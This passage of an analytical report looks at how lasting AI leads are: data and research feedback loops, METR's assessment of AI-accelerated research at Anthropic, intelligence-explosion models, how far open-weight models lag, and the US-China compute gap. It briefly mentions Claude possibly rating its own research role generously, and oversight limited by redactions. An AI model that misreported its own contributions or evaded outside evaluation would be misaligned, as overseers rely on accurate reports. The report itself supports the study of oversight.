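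But a developer can get much of the same signal without customers. It can have a model invent programming problems, try each one many times and keep the solutions that pass automatic tests. This model-generated training material, called synthetic data, is most reliable when a computer can check the answers. It helps less with a sales pitch, where the test is whether the customer buys. Followers can also use distillation to pick up some of what the leader has learned from its users.

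User data plausibly helps developers improve frontier models, especially at coding, but how much is unknown. Nobody seems to have published an experiment on a frontier model that changed only the amount of user data, as the Cliqz experiment did. That leaves little basis for choosing a value for learning by doing in models such as RAND's.

The economist Jason Furman doubts that AI companies will keep their users the way Google and Facebook did. In an interview, he points out that people had to be on Facebook if their friends were, whereas one person can use Claude while another uses ChatGPT (Sweet, 2026, *Who'll win AI race?*). Switching between them has been relatively easy so far. He also suggests that most people may stop needing the best model, just as most drivers don't need a car that goes 500 miles an hour.

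But easy switching may not be enough to help followers. Allcott and colleagues found that switching costs in search were negligible, yet Google kept its users because few of them had tried anything else. If people do move readily to the best model, a company that takes the lead will quickly gain users and their data, but it would lose them just as quickly when a follower overtook it. The data loop would then help whichever company was ahead at the time without protecting the original leader.

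Switching could also become harder as AI products collect more information about individual users. An assistant that has records of years of someone's work, or a coding agent that has records of a company's software, has an advantage over a slightly better model without them. That advantage would be much smaller if customers could take the records with them.

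## Automated AI research at Anthropic and OpenAI

Unlike the data loop, the research loop needs no customers. Anthropic and OpenAI both say their models already help build the next ones. Anthropic has published detailed figures, and in autumn 2026 it let outside evaluators study its internal records.

### The steps of the loop

Making a better model takes four kinds of work. Engineers write code for training models, preparing data and keeping thousands of chips running. Researchers run experiments, usually on small models, to test ideas such as a new mix of training data. Someone has to choose which experiments to run and which results to trust. The company then combines the successful ideas and trains a successor, which takes far more compute than a typical experiment. If the successor is better at these jobs than its predecessor, the next round goes faster.

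At Anthropic, AI now writes most of the code and runs many of the experiments. People still set the direction of research, and AI cannot yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

### Coding and experiments

By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published that June. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code, a tool that lets the model edit and run programs. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic admits that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

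The code seems to work. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude succeeded without correction in 76 percent of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, although another copy of Claude did the grading. In one case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the debugging flag responsible in about two hours by testing one setting at a time. Anthropic estimates that this would normally have taken two or three days.

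Anthropic also gives each new model the same small research task. The model must make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks, and it repeatedly rewrites and times the code. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the original code was, so this does not mean that Anthropic trains its real models 52 times faster. But on the same task, the models went from slightly below a skilled person's result to far above it in under a year.

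A more ambitious test concerned whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, a problem in AI safety. Anthropic scored solutions by how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. A group of Claude agents, which designed every experiment themselves, closed 97 percent over 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

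### Choosing what to try

Research judgment is harder to test, because there is often no agreed right answer. Anthropic reviewed its researchers' real sessions with Claude and picked out 129 moments when the researcher took a detour that wasted time. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what each would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's next step was better than the researcher's. The best model of November 2025 won 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026.

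Anthropic already knew that the researcher had chosen badly at these moments. At another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20 percent of the time. The judge also knew how the researcher's choice had turned out but had to guess how the model's choice would have turned out. The improvement between models is decent evidence that their judgment is getting better, but the test does not show that they choose experiments better than Anthropic's researchers do.

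In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records for July, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories at various levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude rated Claude's role on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude led about 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. It was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of the work and was not fully autonomous in any of it.

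That is a very large change in six months, even if Claude rated itself somewhat generously. But we can't infer from it how much sooner the next model will arrive, because the tasks that people still lead could be the ones that delay the rest.

### How much faster the staff think they are

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks what the exact question was and how long people spent answering it. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

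There are good reasons for doubt. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but it had made them 19 percent slower. AI tools have improved greatly since then, but people may be no better at judging their own speed.

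By October 2026 the informal estimates had risen further. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that staff voting with emoji in Slack polls put the speedup from Anthropic's best internal model at about 12 times on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A lead in AI depends less on how fast the staff work than on how fast the models improve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt to measure the speed of model improvement from outside. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, but did not try out the unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic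 Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The evidence that METR could publish came from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
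|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other ways of analyzing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

The interval in the second row covers only uncertainty about each model's score. Other reasonable choices, such as a different assumption about how task difficulty varies, gave the wider range in the third row, and METR said most of them fit the data about equally well. Anthropic may also have progressed unusually slowly before late 2025, in which case some of the later acceleration was catch-up.

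Progress may instead have jumped once, with an unusually capable model, and then continued at its old speed. A jump would give Anthropic a head start, whereas a research loop should make the pace increase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says one could argue for a single jump at Mythos from the public models alone, but not once the unreleased ones are included. On the forum LessWrong, *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) reports that the data fit quite well with both a jump at Mythos and progress 1.63 times as fast afterward. One year is too short to show whether the pace will keep rising or settle at the new level.

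METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. It guesses that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speedup by October 2026, but that other factors played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to implement, but now try many more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI.

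Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could say only what kinds of evidence were missing, including estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and making models more capable. METR disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that METR could lose future access if it criticized redactions. METR seems unlikely to have invented a strong case to please Anthropic, but the public has to trust its judgment, especially on the figure of 80 percent.

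Anthropic said it made the redactions to keep confidential details from helping its competitors. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that the redacted details could show other labs how to go faster. Evidently the company believes that it has useful methods its rivals lack, and that rivals could copy at least some of them from a description.

Outsiders also tend to learn late how much AI is speeding up research. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was making its research faster, though less than twice as fast. A confidential version put the central estimate just under 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

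Measurement may soon become even harder. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning its models already get nearly everything right.

### OpenAI's goals

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed to have an AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. In February 2026, OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model that was instrumental in creating itself. The team had used early versions for engineering work, which included debugging the model's training, managing its deployment and diagnosing test results. OpenAI did not say in its description how much time this saved.

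OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, a policy for handling dangerous capabilities, sets its most serious threshold for AI self-improvement at a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The doubling that METR estimates at Anthropic would fall well short of that. Anthropic's own threshold is much lower, at twice the fastest sustained pace of progress from before AI contributed much to research.

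### Why eight times the code is not eight times the progress

Speeding up one stage of a project has limited value if the other stages take as long as before. Suppose coding takes 40 percent of the time in a research project. If AI makes coding eight times as fast, the project finishes about 1.5 times as fast. Even instant coding would only raise that to 1.7. Programmers call this Amdahl's law. This limit already affects Anthropic, where Claude writes code faster than people can review it and staff have more new ideas than they can pursue.

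In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backward from METR's estimate to calculate how much faster the researchers must be working. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The calculation has three steps.

AI capabilities improve through both more training compute and better algorithms. If the two had been contributing equally, and compute kept growing at its old rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast as before for the overall rate of progress to double. Cotra gives a range of two to three times.

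Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' labor and compute for experiments. In the simplest economic model, in which the two matter equally,

speed of algorithmic progress = √(labor × experiment compute)

so with a fixed amount of experiment compute, tripling the speed takes nine times the labor, and doubling it takes four times.

Lastly, researchers find the easy improvements first. After months of faster progress, the remaining ideas are harder to find, so keeping up the new pace takes more help from AI. Cotra finally guesses, with great uncertainty, that researchers must be getting about ten times as much done. That is close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff reported, but neither number is precise enough to confirm the other.

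### Could the loop run away?

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), consider what would happen if AI did all of the research and the supply of chips stayed fixed. Better software would let the same chips do more research, which would improve the software again, but good ideas would become harder to find. Which effect is stronger depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles.

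If *r* is above 1, software improves faster than ideas get harder to find, and each doubling takes less time than the last. If *r* is below 1, progress slows down. When research effort grows in proportion to software efficiency, each doubling takes 2^((1−*r*)/*r*) times as long as the one before. In a follow-up the same year, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a central guess for *r* of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If the first doubling takes a year, the second would take about 11 months at the central guess, 34 months at the low end of the range, and 7 months at the high end.

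| *r* | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 12 months | 34 months | 96 months | 272 months |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.7 months | 9.5 months | 8.5 months |
| 3.6 | 12 months | 7.3 months | 4.4 months | 2.7 months |

The range is wide because nobody has good records of research effort and software efficiency for frontier AI. The value could also fall as software approaches any limits.

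The main objection is that researchers need chips to test their ideas, so even a million AI researchers would be of little use if they had too little compute to share. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They compared two models but could not tell from the data which was right. In the basic model, labor could substitute for compute quite easily, which would allow an explosion. The second model took into account that frontier experiments need more compute as the best AI models grow. In that model, labor and compute had to increase together, and an explosion on fixed chips looked unlikely.

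Those who expect an explosion reply that AI researchers would choose experiments more carefully, learn more from small ones and make each one cheaper to run. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. This is evidence against the objection in the short term, but Anthropic redacted the details. Cotra's square-root formula is a middle position in which extra labor always helps, but by less and less.

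Feedback that is currently too weak for an explosion could also become strong enough later. Cunningham and colleagues estimated in 2026 that it was below the self-sustaining level but rising. They studied research that people and AI do together, while Eth and Davidson assume that AI does the research without people. Cotra argues that a simple extrapolation of Anthropic's acceleration would lead to superintelligence within a year. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from the automation index to nearly full automation by the end of 2027. Both projections extend far beyond very few data points, and Anthropic says that the last step, good judgment about what to research, may need a new idea.

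### Does the loop favor the leader?

Suppose that two companies each improve by 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index and that the leader is three months ahead. Once a company's models reach a certain level, they double its rate of improvement. The leader reaches that level first and improves twice as fast as the follower for three months, until the follower reaches it too. How the lead changes depends on how much the follower speeds up, and when.

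| Follower's research | Gap a year after the leader speeds up | Time lag |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles in speed at the same level of capability | 7 points | 3 months |
| Speeds up by only half at that level | 12 points | 5 months |
| Doubles in speed when the leader's does | 3.5 points | 1.5 months |

In the first case, the research loop doubles the capability gap but does not change the time lag. The lead stops growing as soon as the follower has also automated its research. In the second case, the lead grows for longer because the same quality of AI helps the follower less. That could happen if the follower has fewer chips for experiments or hasn't learned to organize its research around AI.

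The third case is possible if the leader sells access to its model and the follower uses it for research. The loop then gives both companies the same gain in points per year, and the follower ends up fewer months behind. A leader can prevent this by keeping its best models in house, but it then gives up the income they would bring. METR's evidence shows that Anthropic used models internally before releasing them, and also used some that it had not released.

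METR's estimate is lower, at 1.4 times, in the analysis that includes other developers. This might mean that rivals aren't speeding up as much as Anthropic, but METR offers two other explanations, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others are. Without a similar investigation at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, it is unclear whether the loop is widening Anthropic's lead or speeding up all of the top companies together.

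Kokotajlo's argument that gradual progress can still produce a decisive lead fits the first case well. If *r* is 1.2, a three-month lead amounts to a quarter of a doubling in software efficiency at first and about a third by the fourth doubling. If *r* is 3.6, it amounts to more than a whole doubling by the fourth. Kokotajlo also expected that leaks would not speed up along with research. If so, a stolen method might still take six months to reach a follower, while a leader moving twice as fast would make a year's worth of progress at the old pace.

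So far, though, the acceleration is far below the 60-fold speedup that his scenario requires. METR estimates a twofold speedup, and only in the improvement of AI models. Even if Cotra is right that researchers work ten times as fast, most of that gain is lost before it reaches the finished model, and more would be lost before it reached factories and armies.

Followers are also building systems that automate AI research. *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (2025), by Liu and colleagues, most of them in Shanghai, describes a system that proposed new designs for language models, wrote the code and tested them. It ran 1,773 experiments over 20,000 hours of chip time and found 106 designs that the researchers considered state of the art for their type. The models were tiny by frontier standards, and many small improvements of this kind disappear in full-size models. The number of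 discoveries rose steadily with the compute used, which would favor whoever has the most chips.

MiniMax, a Chinese company that makes open-weight models, reported in March 2026 that its M2.7 model could handle 30 to 50 percent of a researcher's workflow in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error. The model also spent more than 100 rounds rewriting its surrounding software, testing each change and keeping the ones that helped. MiniMax chose its own measure, so the figure is not comparable with Anthropic's 26 percent. Still, a company without the world's best model was already using AI for a good part of its research, as one would expect if followers automate at about the same level of capability as the leader did.

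## How fast rivals have caught up since 2025

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, which works through problems step by step before answering. OpenAI had released the first such model four months earlier. AI-related shares plunged on the news that a much smaller company had followed so quickly.

Several groups have since measured how far behind followers are. They mostly compare open-weight models with closed ones, which customers can use only through services the developer controls. The best open-weight models now come from Chinese companies and the best closed ones from American companies, so the results are a rough guide to how far Chinese companies trail American ones.

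### Is the lag shrinking?

Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures the time from the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high as an open-weight model to the day the open-weight model's weights became public. Epoch AI averages the lag on its own index over a longer period, most recently in Edwards and Emberson's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026). In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looks for the closed model that did about as well as an open-weight model on its hacking tests. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) measures how long open-weight models took to match the first closed model of each new type.

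| Source | What it measures | Earlier lag | Later lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, on release | 130 days (DeepSeek R1, January 2025) | 64 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026) |
| Edwards and Emberson | General ability, average | 3 months (October 2025 estimate) | 4 months (January to May 2026) |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | 6 to 10 months (most of 2025) | 4 to 7 months (mid-2026) |
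| Cloutier and colleagues | Time to match a new type of model | 8.5 months (reasoning models, from September 2024) | 4.8 to 6 months (agents, from late 2025) |

Three of the four lags got shorter, but other evidence makes the trend less clear. Raschka also found that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind in July 2024, so the 64-day lag of Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, may be a return to an earlier level. Two other analyses disagree about whether the gap has narrowed since early 2025. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds the widest gap, nearly ten months, for DeepSeek's V3 in December 2024, and gaps of 2 to 3.5 months more recently. *How far behind are open models?* uses different benchmarks and finds that the gap was smallest around the release of R1, a month after V3.

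Even R1's catch-up time depends on the benchmarks. At its release, R1 matched OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, by Raschka's measure. On the tests Cloutier and colleagues chose, it fell 12 points short, and DeepSeek closed that gap only with an updated version in May 2025.

Epoch AI's estimates come closest to a consistent series, and they show a slight increase in the gap. The average gap on its index rose from about 7 points to 8, but Epoch re-estimated its scores in between, so gaps measured in months are easier to compare than gaps measured in points. In October 2025, 7 points was about the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. In the later data, those two models are less than 3 points apart.

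The four-month lag and the 8-point gap also don't match very well, since 8 points is nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year. Part of the explanation may be that records rise in jumps. If the best closed model's score goes from 150 to 154 in a day, the lag of an open-weight model that later scores 151 is measured from that day, even though the closed model was already three points better. Lags measured this way therefore tend to understate how far behind the follower is.

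The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement, because it grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives the lag as of October 2026. The best open-weight model it compared was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai (Zhipu AI), which scored between closed models from March and April. Cloutier and colleagues were already writing about GLM-5.3 in August, so it was probably four or five months behind when it came out. That falls within AISI's range, and the higher figure for October is no sign that the lag is growing.

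Across the measurements, Chinese companies are three to seven months behind American ones, and the gap has shown no consistent trend since R1. That corresponds to a *k* near zero in the equation for leads, meaning that the leaders' advantages, including many more chips, have roughly offset the forces that help followers catch up.

However, if METR is right that Anthropic is now improving its models about twice as fast as before, a follower that stays four months behind will trail by about twice as much in ability as it did before. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu AI, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

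### Leads between American companies

Leads among the top American companies have been shorter. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, 2026, scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, beating the previous record of 169 held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That five-point gap is about four months of progress at the usual rate. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in *The Epoch Brief* that the new score was above the trend for reasoning models but "just one data point".

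Eight days later, Epoch AI reported in Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with Fable 5.2. OpenAI could not have built a frontier model in eight days, so it must have been close behind Anthropic, or level with it, before Fable 5.2 came out. Who holds the record on the index depends on who released a model most recently as well as on who is ahead. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic have released a model every 51 days on average since late 2025, compared with every 120 days in the previous period.

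Google has also shown that a leading company can fall behind and recover. In October 2026, its Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, three points below the leaders. Mantell and Stewart (2026) wrote in an earlier issue of *The Epoch Brief* that this was the closest Google had been to the frontier since February.

Which company is ahead depends on the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second to Anthropic's Fable 5.2 in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). It came first in Kan, Megalaa and colleagues' *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026), a test of work in eleven fields including law, finance and chip design, but did badly at software engineering. OpenAI's previous model had the same weakness. It set a record in mathematics but was three points behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at software engineering (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not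 on software engineering*). Because AI research involves so much programming, Anthropic could have an advantage in using its models to build better ones, even if the two companies are tied in general ability.

### How followers catch up

Followers start with published research, which saves them the work of discovering new methods themselves. Even an announcement without technical details shows them that something is possible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which a small team of academics nearly reproduced within seven months despite limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, several companies built reasoning models within months, some with several times less compute.

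However, leaders can also use the research that followers publish. DeepSeek, for example, has published methods that make models cheaper to train and run, and American companies are free to use them. Copying also takes time, since even a follower that fully understood a new model on the day it came out would need perhaps three months to train its own. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, so copying has not replaced research.

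Staff who change companies bring knowledge that isn't in any paper, such as which promising ideas failed. But people move both to and from the leading companies, and the leaders pay more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for cost of living, and most Chinese AI researchers who move to American institutions stay there. Nobody has a good estimate of how much these moves narrow the gap, but they may well help the leaders more than their rivals.

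Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, probably helps rivals catch up the most, relative to what leaders gain in return. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (short pieces of text) from Claude, far more than the roughly 4 billion that were enough to distill DeepSeek's R1 into smaller models.

Those smaller models show that a distilled model can nearly match the original on one test and do much worse on another. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's answers scored 94 percent on a set of mathematics problems, against 97 percent for R1. On difficult science questions, it scored 62 percent against R1's 72. A model with only 1.5 billion parameters scored 84 percent in mathematics but 34 percent in science.

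Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a follower reach broadly similar ability with several times less compute, but not ten times less. The follower still has to do its own reinforcement learning. Leaders can also sell their best models only to selected customers, or not at all.

A model's weights are a file, and anyone who stole it could run the model immediately, given enough chips, which would cut the lag for that model almost to zero. The best open-weight models have stayed months behind, so stolen weights are probably not the main reason that Chinese companies keep up. This is weak evidence, though, because a government or company that stole a model might use it secretly. A thief also couldn't learn from the weights how to train the next model, so theft would help most if it happened repeatedly or included the leader's research notes.

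Independent discovery is the most likely explanation for ties between American companies, as with GPT-6.2 Astra. It must also have helped Moonshot. Customers could use Kimi K3.1 Pro from October 23 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), 52 days after Anthropic released Fable 5.1, the closed model it matched. Moonshot might have had time to add some distilled data, but most of the work must already have been under way. Still, the biggest ideas have tended to come from the companies with the most compute. Google developed the transformer (the design behind modern language models), and OpenAI developed the first reasoning models.

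Better methods also keep reducing the compute needed to reach any given level of capability. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about a tenth of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148, against GPT-5's 150. The compute estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, but the gap is large enough that Kimi K2.5 should still come out as having used much less. Part of the saving comes from copying and distillation, so better methods aren't an entirely separate way of catching up.

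When training gets cheaper, the leader can use the savings to train a better model, so cheaper training alone doesn't close the gap. Epoch AI concludes that followers with a tenth of the compute probably can't catch up at the frontier, although another breakthrough like reasoning models might change that. It thinks the lag has stayed fairly constant because the compute gap has too.

### Why the measured lag may mislead

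*How far behind are open models?* compared eight private benchmarks with nine public ones and found that open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones but only 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones. Tuning a model to a benchmark is harder when the questions are secret, so the difference is good evidence that public scores make followers look closer than they are, although the private tests may also cover harder skills.

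Experience at work supports the same conclusion. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 could outscore Claude Fable 5 on the benchmarks they chose, but they prefer Fable for their daily work, partly because Anthropic's software around the model is better. Epoch AI gave six models realistic tasks from its staff's work, and none was reliably good enough. The closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding, while the open-weight models struggled even with those.

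Followers also seem to be further behind on longer tasks. On AISI's short hacking exercises, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was about as good as a closed model released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests.

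The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2 and judged it to be about four months behind in cybersecurity and similar in overall ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Epoch AI found the opposite pattern, with open-weight models lagging more in cybersecurity than in general, so a single number for the lag leaves a lot out.

Most of these measurements also leave out models that leaders have not released. After training GPT-4, OpenAI waited 218 days to release it. Cloutier and colleagues consider a case in which Anthropic finished training Claude Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days before it released Fable 5. If a similar delay applied to the models in Raschka's comparison, Moonshot would be almost seven months behind Anthropic's internal models rather than three. Followers may also hold models back, but probably for less time.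 If leaders spent longer on safety testing, the measured lag would also shrink, even if followers got no faster.

### Are AI leads durable?

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites fast catch-up by rivals as a reason not to weaken safety rules. Governments that give up safeguards for speed assume their lead will last, but the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months. If a lead disappears that quickly, the loss of safety outlasts it.

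The evidence since then supports part of this argument. Followers have matched most advances within about half a year, sometimes at a much lower price. AISI estimated that DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost 28 cents per task on hacking exercises, compared with $12.50 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. In September 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) announced that models comparable to Claude Mythos Preview had arrived, five months after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release because it was so good at hacking. GLM-5.3 was still five points behind Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index.

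The best reply is that a leader can stay ahead even if none of its advances stays exclusive. By the time followers match one model, the leader is selling a better one. Interconnects has described open models as in "perpetual catch-up", and its *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could also pull ahead by training on user feedback. Staying ahead can be very profitable. Anthropic added more than $65 billion in annualized revenue between May 2025 and August 2026, although open-weight models were rarely more than several months behind. In the compute loop, that income pays for the next model.

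So *Mutually Assured Deregulation* is right that individual advances spread quickly, but the leading American companies have stayed ahead for almost two years since R1. They have needed new research and more chips to do so, and their rivals' lag has not clearly grown. Their lead looks more like one they maintain at great expense than one that reinforces itself.

The policy argument still has some force despite this reply. Suppose followers always trail by four months because they depend on copying the leader. If looser rules let the leader release a model two months sooner, the followers' version will also arrive about two months sooner, and the lead will not grow. Looser rules would lengthen the lead only if they sped up the leader's own research without helping followers, or if the extra months were enough to start a much stronger research loop.

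Epoch AI says AI could widen the gap in this way over the next few years, because companies with more compute can run more copies of the best models to do research, but it treats this as a wildcard. So far, public measurements don't show a widening gap. Anthropic's progress seems to have sped up from late 2025, but a year later Moonshot released a model with one of the shortest lags on record.

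## The computing gap between the United States and China

Chinese companies have stayed within several months of American ones since DeepSeek released R1, although they have far fewer chips. If the compute loop is strong, they can't keep this up, because American companies will keep using their higher income to buy more chips, both to develop better models and to serve more customers. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue in *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment study, that this gives a critical advantage to developers that get their data centers running early.

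The loop could stall if extra compute improved models only slightly, or if the extra income didn't cover the cost of the chips. Companies in China face a more basic obstacle, which is that they can't get enough chips.

### The size of the gap

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) puts the US advantage over China in AI compute at about 9 to 1. Bogaart and colleagues report that the United States has received 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 and China about 10 percent, a ratio of about 7 to 1.

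Older estimates of the gap are lower. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives the United States about 75 percent and China 15 percent, or 5 to 1. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives 77 and 12 percent, or about 6 to 1. The estimates measure different things, so they don't show that the gap has nearly doubled since then. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* covers about 500 supercomputers that researchers could find in public data, whereas Bogaart and colleagues track where chips end up.

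These estimates may all leave out compute that Chinese companies rent from American cloud providers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates this at between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. (One H100-equivalent is the computing power of an Nvidia H100, a chip that began shipping in 2022.) Chipmakers have sold about 20 million H100-equivalents since 2022, so China's share of a tenth is about 2 million. Even the low figure for rented compute would increase that by a third. The high figure is an upper limit on what is possible.

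The gap between the largest single sites is wider. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the computing capacity of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest AI data centers in China. It uses satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the buildings could use, and Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably inside. The estimate is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval of 36,000 to 141,000. This was about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

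Colossus 2 has grown since. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* listed it at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents on November 27, 2026, which brings Horinger down to 5.5 percent of its capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Chinese site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. Meanwhile, the computing capacity of the world's largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

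A very large site is useful for training a very large model, but it does not guarantee that the model will be good. SpaceX develops its own AI, yet it rents part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic, whose models are better.

Other countries are further behind than China. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the European Union's share of high-performance AI compute at less than 5 percent. Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together seem to have less computing power than a single site that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana.

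### Why China is short of chips

China has plenty of electricity and builds quickly. At Horinger, workers began clearing land in October 2023, and the first building was running 20 months later. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that American projects take about 24 months from approval to first operation.

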